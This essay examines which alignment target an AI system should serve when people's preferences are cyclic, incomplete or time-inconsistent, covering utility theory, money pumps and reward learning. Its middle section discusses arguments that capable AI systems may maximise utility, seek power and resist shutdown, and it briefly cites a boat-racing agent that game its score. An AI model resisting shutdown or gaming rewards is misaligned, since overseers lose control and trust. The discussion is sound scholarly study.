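# What AI Should Be Aligned With: Consistent Preferences or Inconsistent People

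## What an alignment target is, and how people are inconsistent

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions or values. LaCroix observes in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) that this standard definition does not specify which values count, or whose. An alignment target fills this gap. It is whatever an AI system's behaviour ought to match or serve, such as a user's instructions, preferences or interests, or the norms of a society. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) follows Klingefjord and colleagues in defining a target as a data structure that steers a model, such as a written list of values. The advantage of the wider definition is that we can still ask whether the list is a good one.

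Many researchers do not state their alignment target. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) collected 281 language-processing papers on socially desirable AI behaviour and had annotators label each paper's target from its abstract. The most common label was "underspecified". Some of these papers may define their target after the abstract, but in the part of the collection that was read more closely, few authors justified their choices with any theory.

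Most proposals for an alignment target start from people, which is awkward because people want incompatible things, change their minds and act against principles they sincerely hold. Some theorists would have an AI system work out a consistent set of preferences from all this and serve that set. Others think that certain contradictions are part of a human life, and that a well-designed system would help people without first making them consistent.

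### Six targets and one shopping order

Ana, an invented person, has an ageing father and a job offer abroad. She can stay near her father (A), move abroad for the job (B), or take the job and commute every week (C). When she chooses between two options at a time, she mostly picks B over A, C over B, and A over C. She also wants to stop smoking but keeps buying cigarettes.

Suppose an AI assistant does Ana's shopping, and one evening she types "same order as last week". She is thinking of the food and has forgotten the carton of cigarettes on the list. In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six possible targets for such an assistant. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) still uses a condensed version of his list.

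| Target | The assistant does | Ana's order |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what Ana tells it to do | Everything from last week, cigarettes included |
| Intentions | what Ana means by telling it | The food only |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows that she prefers | Cigarettes included, since she keeps buying them |
| Ideal preferences | what she would want if she were informed and rational | Probably no cigarettes, unless a fully informed Ana would still smoke |
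| Interests | what is best for her, objectively | No cigarettes, and perhaps an offer of help with quitting |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that | Open to argument: her smoke may harm her father, and an adult has a right to decide about her own health |

Each of these targets has a known weakness. An AI that obeys literally can give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. Similarly, an AI agent that learned to maximise its score in a boat-racing game circled endlessly, collecting points, and never finished the race. A person's intentions may be malicious or rest on false beliefs. Revealed preferences partly reflect addiction and ignorance, and people who have had few opportunities often come to want little, so a system that served their choices could entrench their deprivation. Ideal preferences can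 still be harmful, since someone may know all the facts about smoking, reason flawlessly about how to get what they want, and still want to smoke. Aligning an AI with Ana's interests doesn't settle what it should do when they clash with her father's. People disagree about values, so somebody has to choose which ones an AI should follow. Gabriel favoured this last target, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

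Choosing a target would not be enough to align an AI system. Großmann separates the normative problem of deciding what the target should be from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want, and adds the dynamic problem that the target changes over time and the AI system may cause the change. Ana's case raises all three. Somebody must decide whether her purchases or her resolution to quit should determine the target. Her choices among A, B and C do not clearly show what she wants. And an assistant that showed her job advertisements every morning might make her want to move.

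### Preferences, utility functions and values

A preference is an attitude that ranks one option above another. "Ana prefers staying in her father's town to moving abroad" reports a preference, but "Ana likes her father's town" does not, because it makes no comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that preferences are also subjective, in that they belong to somebody. This separates them from claims that one thing is simply better than another.

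People disagree about what makes a statement of preference true. On the revealed-preference view, which is popular among economists, preferring cigarettes just means choosing them, so Ana prefers smoking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists think a preference is a judgement that explains choices but isn't identical to them. On their view, Ana may prefer not to smoke even while buying the carton.

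A utility function gives each option a number, so that the person's preferences amount to wanting the higher number. Not every set of preferences allows this. For a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences meet two conditions:

- Completeness: for any options X and Y, the person finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X.
- Transitivity: if she finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then she finds X at least as good as Z.

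Ana's choices, read as preferences, violate transitivity. Her utilities would have to satisfy u(B) > u(A), u(C) > u(B) and u(A) > u(C), which together imply u(A) > u(A), a contradiction. She makes these choices only most of the time, but on the usual models of error, occasional mistakes would not explain the cycle. If she had a fixed ranking, she would still choose the higher-ranked option most of the time in every pair.

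Numbers of this kind record only the order of the options. To measure how far apart the options are, decision theorists use lotteries. A traveller might like Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and be indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. This sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability is the lottery's expected utility. Expected utility can represent preferences over lotteries only if they meet some further conditions. Preferences are consistent if they contain no cycles and meet all the other conditions for a utility function to represent them.

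Consistency doesn't restrict what a person wants. Arbital's online explainer *Utility function* points out that nothing in utility theory requires chocolate ice cream to have more utility than vanilla. The theory is also distinct from utilitarianism, a moral philosophy with a similar name.

Values are broader than preferences. Dönmez and Falenska, drawing on social science, describe values as fairly abstract goals or priorities that orient a person's preferences across many situations, whereas norms are expectations about conduct in a particular role or setting. Ana values both loyalty to her father and her own independence. These values influence how she ranks A, B and C, but neither is itself a ranking. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a "thin" concept because it means only that one thing is better than another, while a word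 like "loyal" both describes conduct and commends it. Two people may both prefer option A, one from loyalty and the other from fear of flying, and an assistant that knew only their preference could not predict how either would judge a fourth option.

### Kinds of inconsistency

Ana's preferences among A, B and C are cyclic. She need not be confused to have them, because a different consideration may dominate each comparison. She thinks of her career when comparing staying with moving, her father when comparing moving with commuting, and the weekly flights when comparing commuting with staying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory has a similar case, in which speed is the salient feature for one pair of cars, safety for another and beauty for the third. Philosophers dispute whether such a cycle is an error. John Broome holds that transitivity is part of what "better"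 means. Others see no reason for preferences to be transitive if the salient feature changes from pair to pair. A trader could exploit Ana with a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to her, that leaves her with less than she started with. Cycles are an old problem for economists. May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, partly from experiments, that utility theory cannot reflect people's actual preferences in many economic situations, even approximately.

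Reversals caused by framing look much more like mistakes. A patient agrees to an operation when told that 90 in 100 patients survive it, but refuses when told that 10 in 100 die. The operation is the same, and the patient would presumably find it hard to defend the two answers after seeing the descriptions side by side. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count framing effects among the systematic departures from the standard model of choice, which adding random noise to the model does not account for.

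Some preferences reverse over time. On Thursday a man prefers a run on Saturday morning to an extra hour in bed, at seven on Saturday he prefers the bed, and by noon he wishes he had run. If he switched only because the bed was near, the switch looks like an error, and his regret is some evidence that it was. But preferences can also change because a person has learned something or their life has changed, and a woman who wanted to live in the city at twenty and the countryside at fifty has made no mistake.

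Weakness of will need not involve a change of ranking. Ana may judge at the till that she would do better to put the carton back, and buy it anyway. She then falls short of a standard she still holds. An observer who sees only the purchase cannot tell whether she acted against her own judgment or has stopped wanting to quit.

Preferences can also have gaps, where a person prefers neither of two options but does not find them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between a democratic country where she is at severe risk of poverty and a country with material security and no political freedoms. If she found the two equally good, a slightly higher salary in the secure country would lead her to choose it, but with a gap it may well leave her as undecided as before. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports a study by Cettolin and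 Riedl in which about half the participants chose in ways that did not fit standard models of rational preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that gaps occur.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences sorts gaps in a person's preferences by whether the person could close them. More knowledge or reflection would close some gaps in exactly one way. It could close others in several ways, with nothing to determine which. A third kind would never close. For example, someone may never be able to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Only the first kind suggests a shortcoming in the person, and a mild one. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires complete preferences.

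The values behind a person's preferences can conflict even when the preferences are entirely consistent. A man whose friend shows him a dull manuscript may care about both honesty and kindness. He may decide at once to be honest and still regard the hurt he causes as a real loss. It is hard to see which of the two values he should dismiss as an error.

Finally, people act against principles they profess. For example, a woman believes that everyone should fly less but flies to see her sister every summer. Psychologists call this the attitude-behaviour gap. Li notes that circumstances may constrain what people do, or that people may be trading one value off against another. The woman may also be weak-willed, or her principle may have exceptions she has never spelled out. Without knowing which explanation is correct, we cannot say whether she is making an error.

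One way to find out whether inconsistent choices are mistakes is to confront people with their inconsistencies. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave laboratory subjects an incentive to report which axioms (formal rules of consistency) they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The subjects then chose among lotteries and could reconsider any choice that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many revised their choices to fit the rules. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used a similar procedure in a survey, reasoning that people's "untutored" choices may reflect mistakes rather than preferences.

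The people who revised their choices judged their inconsistency to be a mistake. That does not show that people who stand by their choices are mistaken, and *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) raises the possibility that some people regard their violations as rational and maintain them on purpose. Ana's decision is also very different from a choice between lotteries. To repair her cycle, she would have to set aside her career, her father or her dread of the flights in one of the comparisons, and she might not see that as correcting a mistake.

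### Three separate questions

Discussions of cases like Ana's tend to merge three separate questions, which are whether the person, the AI system's model of the person, and the system's own conduct must be consistent. A familiar argument links all three by claiming that rational people maximise expected utility, so an AI system should represent Ana by a utility function and act to maximise it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues help to separate the steps of this argument. They distinguish the thesis that utility maximisation describes human behaviour well from the theses that it is the standard of rationality for people and machines, and that aligning an AI system with one person means satisfying her preferences. In their view, most approaches to alignment assume at least two of the theses they distinguish.

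Rationality may require Ana to have consistent preferences, but a model can describe her accurately without making them consistent. It can record, without contradiction, that she picks B over A, C over B and A over C, each about seven times in ten. A model that assigns one number to each option cannot represent this pattern, so it must treat at least one of her three regular choices as noise. Reward learning, which infers a utility or reward function from human choices, generally starts from a model of this kind. A designer could have good practical reasons for this simplification, even if Ana's choices were not irrational.

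Disagreement can make a group's preferences inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. Suppose that three relatives vote on Ana's options. One ranks C above B above A, another ranks B above A above C, and the third ranks A above C above B. By two votes to one, the family prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, the same cycle as Ana's. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox. An AI system that served the whole family would have to deal with the cycle.

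Consistency can also mean different things when applied to the system's own conduct. An assistant that always acts on Ana's latest choice follows a steady rule, but as the pairs came up, it would book a removal van, cancel the van in favour of weekly flights, and then cancel the flights. Another assistant might hold off on anything hard to undo until Ana had given the same answer for a week. Ana could predict what this one would do, and plan around it, even if she hadn't made up her mind. Someone could want this reliability from an AI system, along with honesty and equal treatment of similar requests, without deciding whether the system should have consistent preferences in the technical sense.

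## Does rationality require consistent preferences?

Most arguments that rational people have consistent preferences rely on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem shows when expected utility can represent somebody's preferences. Showing that anyone ought to have such preferences takes a further argument, and the best-known one is that people with inconsistent preferences can lose money and get nothing in return.

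### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem applies to preferences over lotteries, where a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one possible result. It has four axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, which rule out gaps and cycles and now apply to lotteries as well. The other two are:

- Independence: if a person prefers X to Y, she also prefers a gamble that might give her X to the same gamble with Y in X's place. If Ana prefers moving to staying, she should prefer "heads I move, tails I commute" to "heads I stay, tails I commute", because tails has the same result in both.
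- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when the chance of X is high enough, and worse than Y when it is low enough. Ana would break this axiom if she wanted the job abroad but would turn it down at any risk, however tiny, of her father dying alone.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

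People often break independence. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a version of the Allais paradox in which most subjects prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. In a second group, most prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose one person has both preferences, and give winning nothing a utility of 0. The first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m). Doubling both sides of the second inequality gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first, so no utility function satisfies both.

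The theorem does not show that this person is irrational. Elliott Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorem contains nothing about trades, losses or exploitation. Someone who breaks an axiom can accept it and conclude only that no utility function represents her preferences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, even propose deliberately breaking the continuity axiom. Their AI system would give absolute priority to obeying a shutdown instruction, so that no gain on its task could outweigh disobedience.

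### A money pump for Ana

Suppose Ana has arranged to stay near her father, and a relocation agency offers to change her plans for 100 euros each time. Suppose also that each of her three preferences is strong enough for her to pay that much.

| Offer | Why Ana accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Swap staying (A) for moving (B) | It is better for her career | €100 |
| Swap moving (B) for commuting (C) | She would see her father every week | €200 |
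| Swap commuting (C) for staying (A) | She dreads the weekly flights | €300 |

She ends the round where she began but 300 euros poorer, and she still prefers moving to staying, so the agency can start again. It matters little that Ana makes these choices only most of the time. If she accepts each offer with a probability of 0.7, she will accept all three in a row about one time in three (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). An agency that repeated every offer she refused would need 4.3 offers per round on average.

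Yudkowsky uses pizza toppings and a penny to make the same point. He calls behaviour like Ana's a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy open to her does strictly better. Here she could have refused every offer and kept her money. The general argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone whose preferences break an axiom would accept some series of trades that costs them something they value and gains them nothing.
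2. A rational person would not accept such a series.
3. So a rational person's preferences satisfy the axioms, and by the theorem that person chooses as if maximising expected utility.

Philosophers usually present the argument as a claim about what rationality requires. Thornley notes that people in AI safety use it to predict that sufficiently advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms. Either claim could be true without the other, since a system might fail to do what rationality requires, or developers might train it to be consistent in ways that rationality doesn't require.

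Yudkowsky presents his examples as intuitive reasons to expect that a theorem exists, not as a proof. He adds that they do not determine which consistent ranking to adopt. Three pizza toppings can be strictly ranked in six ways, and any of the six would prevent the loss of the penny.

### Does the agent foresee the trades?

Ana loses 300 euros if she considers the offers one at a time. But suppose the agency describes all three at the start, and the deal ends as soon as she refuses one. She can then reason backwards. She knows she would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her at home and 300 euros poorer. Refusing the second would leave her moving abroad for 100 euros. She prefers moving to staying, and here moving is also 200 euros cheaper, so she would refuse. The first offer is therefore a choice between staying for free and moving for 100 euros, and she accepts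 it. Her preferences are still cyclic, but she pays only once and gets something she prefers to what she had.

A player can avoid losing money in the Allais case in a similar way. Yudkowsky imagines a switch, set to the $1 million prize, and a coin toss that decides whether the player gets to play. Before the toss, she has a 50% chance of $1 million and pays a penny to switch to a 45% chance of $5 million. If the toss lets her play, switching back would make the $1 million certain, so she pays another penny to do that. Whichever way the coin lands, she would have done better to leave the switch alone. But a player who knew from the start that she would switch back could save both pennies by never touching it.

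These escapes do not work against every series of trades. Philosophers have designed money-pump arguments to catch agents who know all the offers in advance, and Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives one for each of the four axioms. His argument for continuity may be weaker than the rest, because someone who breaks continuity will pay a fixed sum to avoid a risk, however small, which may be extravagant but does not guarantee that they end up worse off. Gustafsson also assumes completeness when he argues for the other three axioms, so those arguments do not apply to people whose preferences have gaps.

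If Ana cannot foresee the offers, Thornley argues that we could blame her loss on her lack of knowledge rather than on any defect in her preferences. People with consistent preferences also lose money when they don't know what is coming.

### Is anyone offering the trades?

A real agency is unlikely to money-pump Ana, because it would need to know her three preferences, want her money and be able to supply every option. A swindler who only wanted her money could lie to her about the job, which would work just as well if her preferences were consistent. An AI assistant with a record of her choices could run the pump much more easily than any agency, but a rule against exploiting users would address that risk more directly than changing her preferences would.

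Inconsistent preferences can be expensive even without a swindler. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, about someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. Ana could likewise lose a deposit on a flat, a month's rent while giving notice, and the cost of a removal van.

Yudkowsky's best example of this kind is a hospital administrator, Robert, who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. He can fund a liver transplant that costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, or hygiene training for nurses that costs $10,000 and saves an expected 100. If he pays for the transplant and rejects the training, he spends $990,000 more and saves 99 fewer lives on average. Leaving aside options too large for his budget, Robert has to act as if he put one consistent price on a life,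 even if he finds that idea repugnant. Otherwise, he could save more people by spending the same money differently.

This is a strong argument for consistency when somebody has a settled aim. It also works for several aims at once, as long as the person wants more of each. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange, makes three swaps at inconsistent rates, and ends up with five apples and one orange. She has lost three apples for nothing, however much she values oranges. Ana could make the same mistake with money and free weekends. But we can count Alice's fruit before and after to see her loss. If Ana goes through her cycle once in her head and books nothing, it is hard to say what she has lost.

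### Is a sure loss irrational in itself?

Suppose the agency exists and Ana pays. She ends up with A but 300 euros poorer, and since she likes money, she must agree that this is worse than keeping A and the money. But she also preferred making each swap to stopping. Wherever she stops, she will prefer another option to the one she has, and a critic has to explain why her preference for her starting point matters more than her other preferences.

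The critic can reply that A and A minus 300 euros differ only in money. In the other comparisons, her career, her father and the flights give her reasons to choose different options, but she has no reason to prefer having 300 euros less. I think that is right, and it is a good reason for her not to pay for a series of switches that ends back at A.

It is a weaker reason to give up the cyclic preferences themselves, because she could keep them and make it a policy to stop after paying for one change.

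Ending up where one started with less money isn't always a loss, either. A tourist who flies to Lisbon and back has paid for the days in between. Perhaps Ana valued the weeks in which she expected to move. Staying after planning to move would then be a different outcome for her from staying without having planned it, and her choices would contain no cycle. But if every such difference counts, no behaviour could violate transitivity. For transitivity to rule anything out, somebody has to judge which differences it is reasonable to care about, and the money pump does not help with that judgement.

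### Gaps instead of cycles

Now suppose Ana's preferences have a gap instead of a cycle. She prefers neither staying nor moving, and adding 500 euros to either option would not change that. This can happen when two values have no common scale. She does prefer staying with 500 euros to staying without it.

She holds A plus 500 euros. Someone offers her B in exchange, and she accepts, since she does not prefer what she has. Then someone offers her A alone for B, and she accepts for the same reason. She ends up with A and has lost 500 euros. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this form in 1997, and Gustafsson later discussed it.

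Unlike the pump for cycles, this one works only if Ana happens to accept both swaps, because she could refuse either without going against any preference. Thornley proposes a rule under which an agent never chooses an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Ana turned down A plus 500 euros when she took B, so she refuses plain A, which she considers worse, and keeps B. She has lost nothing by her own standards, and her preferences are still incomplete.

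Thornley also shows that the rule never makes Ana act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance and she can reason backwards. The rule could do so only if it excluded one option as worse than A plus 500 euros and left her with another that was even worse than the excluded one. By transitivity, the remaining option would also be worse than A plus 500 euros. Ana would then have foreseen that the swap could lead only to things worse than what she held, and she would not have made it.

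Following the rule has drawbacks, however. Ana has to remember what she has turned down, and her past limits her choices. Unlike Ana, a sister with identical preferences who had started with B could still swap it for plain A. A critic might object that Ana is letting a decision she can no longer undo determine what she does next. She also behaves exactly like someone who prefers moving to plain staying, so she has lost part of her freedom to choose either.

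The rule also causes problems when something unexpected happens. If the employer withdraws the job after Ana has given up the 500 euros, plain A may be the only option left, and the rule excludes it. She needs an exception for such cases, which are common. Still, a loss she could not have foreseen is poor evidence that her preferences were irrational.

An observer may easily misread someone whose preferences have gaps. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who has to choose between options she cannot compare will look less than fully rational to a machine that learns from her choices, because she may choose at random and later reverse herself. If Ana followed Thornley's rule, the machine could instead wrongly conclude that she firmly preferred to move.

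### Must capable AI systems maximise a utility function?

Whatever rationality requires of people, advanced AI systems might come to maximise expected utility because systems that waste resources do worse. Many researchers worry about this because they expect such systems to seek power and resist shutdown. Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI system will look like an expected utility maximiser to humans who cannot see it defeating its own aims, even if it wastes resources in ways too subtle for them to notice.

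Thornley objects that no theorem supports the step from avoiding dominated strategies to maximising expected utility. Most of the theorems people cite, he says, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, have nothing to do with dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments, which show that someone can face a certain loss on a set of bets, constrain an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. The closest candidate is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky names as the real argument behind his examples. By this theorem, a policy for acting on observations avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But the theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

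A commenter on Thornley's post offered a small theorem in reply. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and never loses money by moving in a loop. Then if it would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, it would not go from 3 back to 1 unless someone paid it. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but replied that it rules out only cycles. It also assumes completeness without stating it as a condition, because the agent has a price for every pair of worlds. The commenter accepted that there were no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but found the definition odd and denied that earlier writers had made the mistake Thornley accused them of. Another reader of *There are no coherence theorems* thought that critics would have to make a stronger case against completeness and rule out other ways of showing that agents with incomplete preferences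 are exploitable.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues differently in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that even a proof that AI systems maximise expected utility would not show that they pursue goals in the worrying sense. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour maximises some utility function, namely one that ranks that history above all others. A machine that cycled through Ana's three options forever, paying each time, would maximise a utility function that ranked doing so highest. To predict what a system will do, we need to know what its utility depends on.

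Defenders reply that this overlooks how developers train AI systems. Training usually rewards results, so a system that gives up resources to go in circles scores badly, and training tends to remove the habit. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the training process, and a different process could have a different effect. Katja Grace (2021) defends this more modest kind of claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that coherence arguments describe a pressure on AI systems. AI Impacts adds that the pressure would not affect a system without preferences of the relevant type, since its choices could not thwart preferences it lacks.

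The strength of the pressure depends on how much effort consistency takes. The philosopher Adam Bales, one of the critics whom Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, doubts that full consistency would be worth the effort. Calculating expected utilities over detailed descriptions of the world quickly becomes intractable, and developers could instead work on making a system better at its job. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles like the one in Ana's family, yet they survive in competitive markets. Bales concludes that competition may push AI systems to behave roughly, but not exactly, like utility maximisers, especially when others are likely to exploit them.

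Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers could build tool-like systems with "locally coherent" preferences, which are consistent within a task but which no single utility function represents. They argue that such systems can still avoid exploitation. If they are right, developers can choose how far to make a system a utility maximiser.

### Advice to someone who minds the loss

For people, the money pump supports conditional advice. If Ana keeps paying to change her plans and minds the expense, she has a reason to change something. The subjects who revised their lottery choices in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment were in a similar position, because they had first endorsed the rules their choices broke. But if Ana thinks the 300 euros is a fair price for finding out how each plan feels, the argument gives her little reason to change.

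Even if she does mind, she has several ways to respond. She could pay for one change and then stop, or wait a month before each booking, and leave her preferences alone. She could also break the cycle by reversing one of its three comparisons, but which one she reverses decides how she will live:

| Comparison she reverses | Resulting ranking | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Moving over staying | A, C, B | Stays near her father |
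| Commuting over moving | B, A, C | Moves abroad |
| Staying over commuting | C, B, A | Commutes every week |

Each of the three rankings is consistent and stops the loss. An AI assistant that corrected Ana's preferences to protect her from exploitation would have to pick one of them, and neither the theorem nor the money pump would justify its choice. It could show her what her changes of plan have cost and explain why they keep recurring. To correct her preferences, it would need other evidence of what she wants or another reason to overrule her.

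## Learning a utility function from inconsistent choices

People's choices are the usual evidence of what they want. To infer utilities from choices, reward learning has to assume a rule that connects the two. The most common rules allow for random mistakes, but Ana's choices follow a regular pattern.

### From choices to utilities

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and finds behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from a paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000, goes from the behaviour to the reward:

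1. A designer describes the situations a person can be in, the actions open to them, and where each action leads.
2. The system records what the person does.
3. The designer assumes a rule by which people turn rewards into actions.
4. The system finds a reward function that, under this rule, makes the recorded actions likely.
5. The system plans its own actions to earn as much of that reward as it can.

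Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system that knows a person's reward function can outperform the person and cope with new surroundings. Copying the person would be simpler, but an assistant that copied Ana's route to work would also copy her detours. If it had instead learned that she wants to arrive early, it could find a faster route.

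The third step usually relies on the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of choosing option c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here E[U(c)] is the expected utility of c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose that staying, moving and commuting had utilities 0, 1 and 2 for Ana. With β = 0, she would choose each option a third of the time. With β = 1, she would choose them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time, and with β = 5 she would choose commuting more than 99% of the time. Every mistake in this model is a random slip, and slips become rarer as the difference in utility grows.

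With only two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(X) − u(Y))))

The constant β is now included in the scale of u. Equal utilities give a probability of 1/2, and a difference in utility of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 gives odds of 2 to 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this is the binary logit model, which economists have long used to study consumer choice.

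Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, uses the pairwise formula. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes the procedure. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one people preferred. They fit a reward model, which scores each answer, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under that formula. Then they train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A shortcut called direct preference optimisation uses the same formula without a separate reward model.

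### Fitting the model to Ana

Suppose an assistant has asked Ana about each pair of options three times. She chose moving (B) over staying (A) twice, commuting (C) over moving twice, and staying over commuting twice.

In the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. Ana picks B over A at odds of 2 to 1 and C over B at 2 to 1, so the model predicts that she will pick C over A at 4 to 1. Instead, she picks A over C at 2 to 1. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general test that some set of utilities reproduces the choices exactly if and only if the logarithms of the odds add up to zero around every cycle. Ana's add up to 3 × ln 2 ≈ 2.08, so no set of utilities reproduces her choices exactly.

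Developers fit the model whether or not the data pass this test. The best-fitting utilities predict the right number of wins for each option. Each of Ana's options won two comparisons against one rival and one against the other, for three wins out of six. Equal utilities predict this, so they fit best, and the model gives a probability of 1/2 for every pair. Ana's options also tie under Borda count, a voting method that gives an option points for each rival it beats. This agrees with a result by Siththaranjan and others, cited in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), that the fitted ranking is the same as the Borda ranking.

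More data would not help. If Ana made 900 choices in the same proportions, they would clearly differ from coin tosses, but the best-fitting utilities would still be equal. An assistant that relied on those utilities would treat her as indifferent, so a small difference such as a cheaper removal van could decide where she lived.

Even the tie depends on how often the assistant asks each question. If it asked about moving and staying twice as often as about each of the other pairs, the best fit would rank moving first, commuting second and staying last. It would predict that Ana picks moving over commuting 53% of the time, but she does so only a third of the time. The assistant would recommend moving abroad because it had asked about one pair more often than the others.

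*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) confirms that no model that gives each option a single score can represent the cycle, but some newer models can. According to *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), scoring options on several dimensions doesn't help if the system adds up the scores before it decides, but a model that judges each pair directly doesn't have this limit.

A system that represents the cycle still needs a way to choose among the options. One approach is Nash learning from human feedback, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes as a game between two players. Each player proposes an option, and the player whose option the person would pick wins. For Ana, this game has the same structure as rock-paper-scissors, so the solution is to propose each option a third of the time. Choosing at random may be a good way to vary a chatbot's answers, but it is an odd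 basis for deciding whether somebody should emigrate.

### One choice in the morning, another in the evening

Suppose an assistant suggests how a man could spend his free evenings. He always picks the gym over television when it asks in the morning, and television over the gym when it asks in the evening. If it asks equally often at both times, the Bradley–Terry model gives the two options equal utilities and predicts that he will pick each with probability 1/2, even though his choice depends only on the time of day.

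This failure is harder to detect than Ana's. Two options cannot form a cycle, so the data pass the test, and the predicted 1/2 matches how often he picks the gym overall. The result again depends on which questions the assistant asks. If three-quarters of them come in the evening, the fitted odds that he chooses television over the gym are 3 to 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that when preferences differ across contexts or groups, this kind of fitting can behave like a hidden social welfare function, meaning a rule for combining many people's interests into one ranking. Here, it in effect combines one man's morning and evening preferences, weighted by how often the assistant asks at each time.

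A designer can give the man separate utilities for mornings and evenings, which would predict his choices perfectly. But suppose his gym offers him a nonrefundable yearly membership. One utility favors buying it, the other favors refusing it, and neither includes a way to choose between them. If the record didn't include times, the designer couldn't even separate the two utilities, because the man's choices would look like those of two people sharing a phone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for groups of annotators, finding that pairwise choices alone aren't enough to identify the mixture of preferences in the group.

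### Modelling the mistakes

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to do better by modelling people's errors. They were thinking of people like Ana, who smoke every day and wish they didn't. A model can predict such a person's purchases very well and still be wrong about what they value.

Their model includes false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a delay of d days divides a reward's value by 1 + kd. If k = 1, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them today. But they prefer $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 today) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23). On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

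To test the model, they imagined a diner walking through a grid of streets with donut shops and a vegetarian cafe. A "naive" diner sets off for the cafe, passes a donut shop and gives in. A "sophisticated" diner foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. In one test, a diner ate donuts on two days and reached the cafe by the longer route on another. A model that doesn't allow for time inconsistency would infer that the diner preferred donuts. The new model gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the cafe, since the detour makes the most sense for someone avoiding temptation.

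When Evans and colleagues showed the same three days to 50 people, 54% thought the diner preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this result is compatible with an even split. People gave clearer answers in another experiment, where they knew that the diner had gone to the cafe before, and rated temptation as the most plausible explanation of the diner's route.

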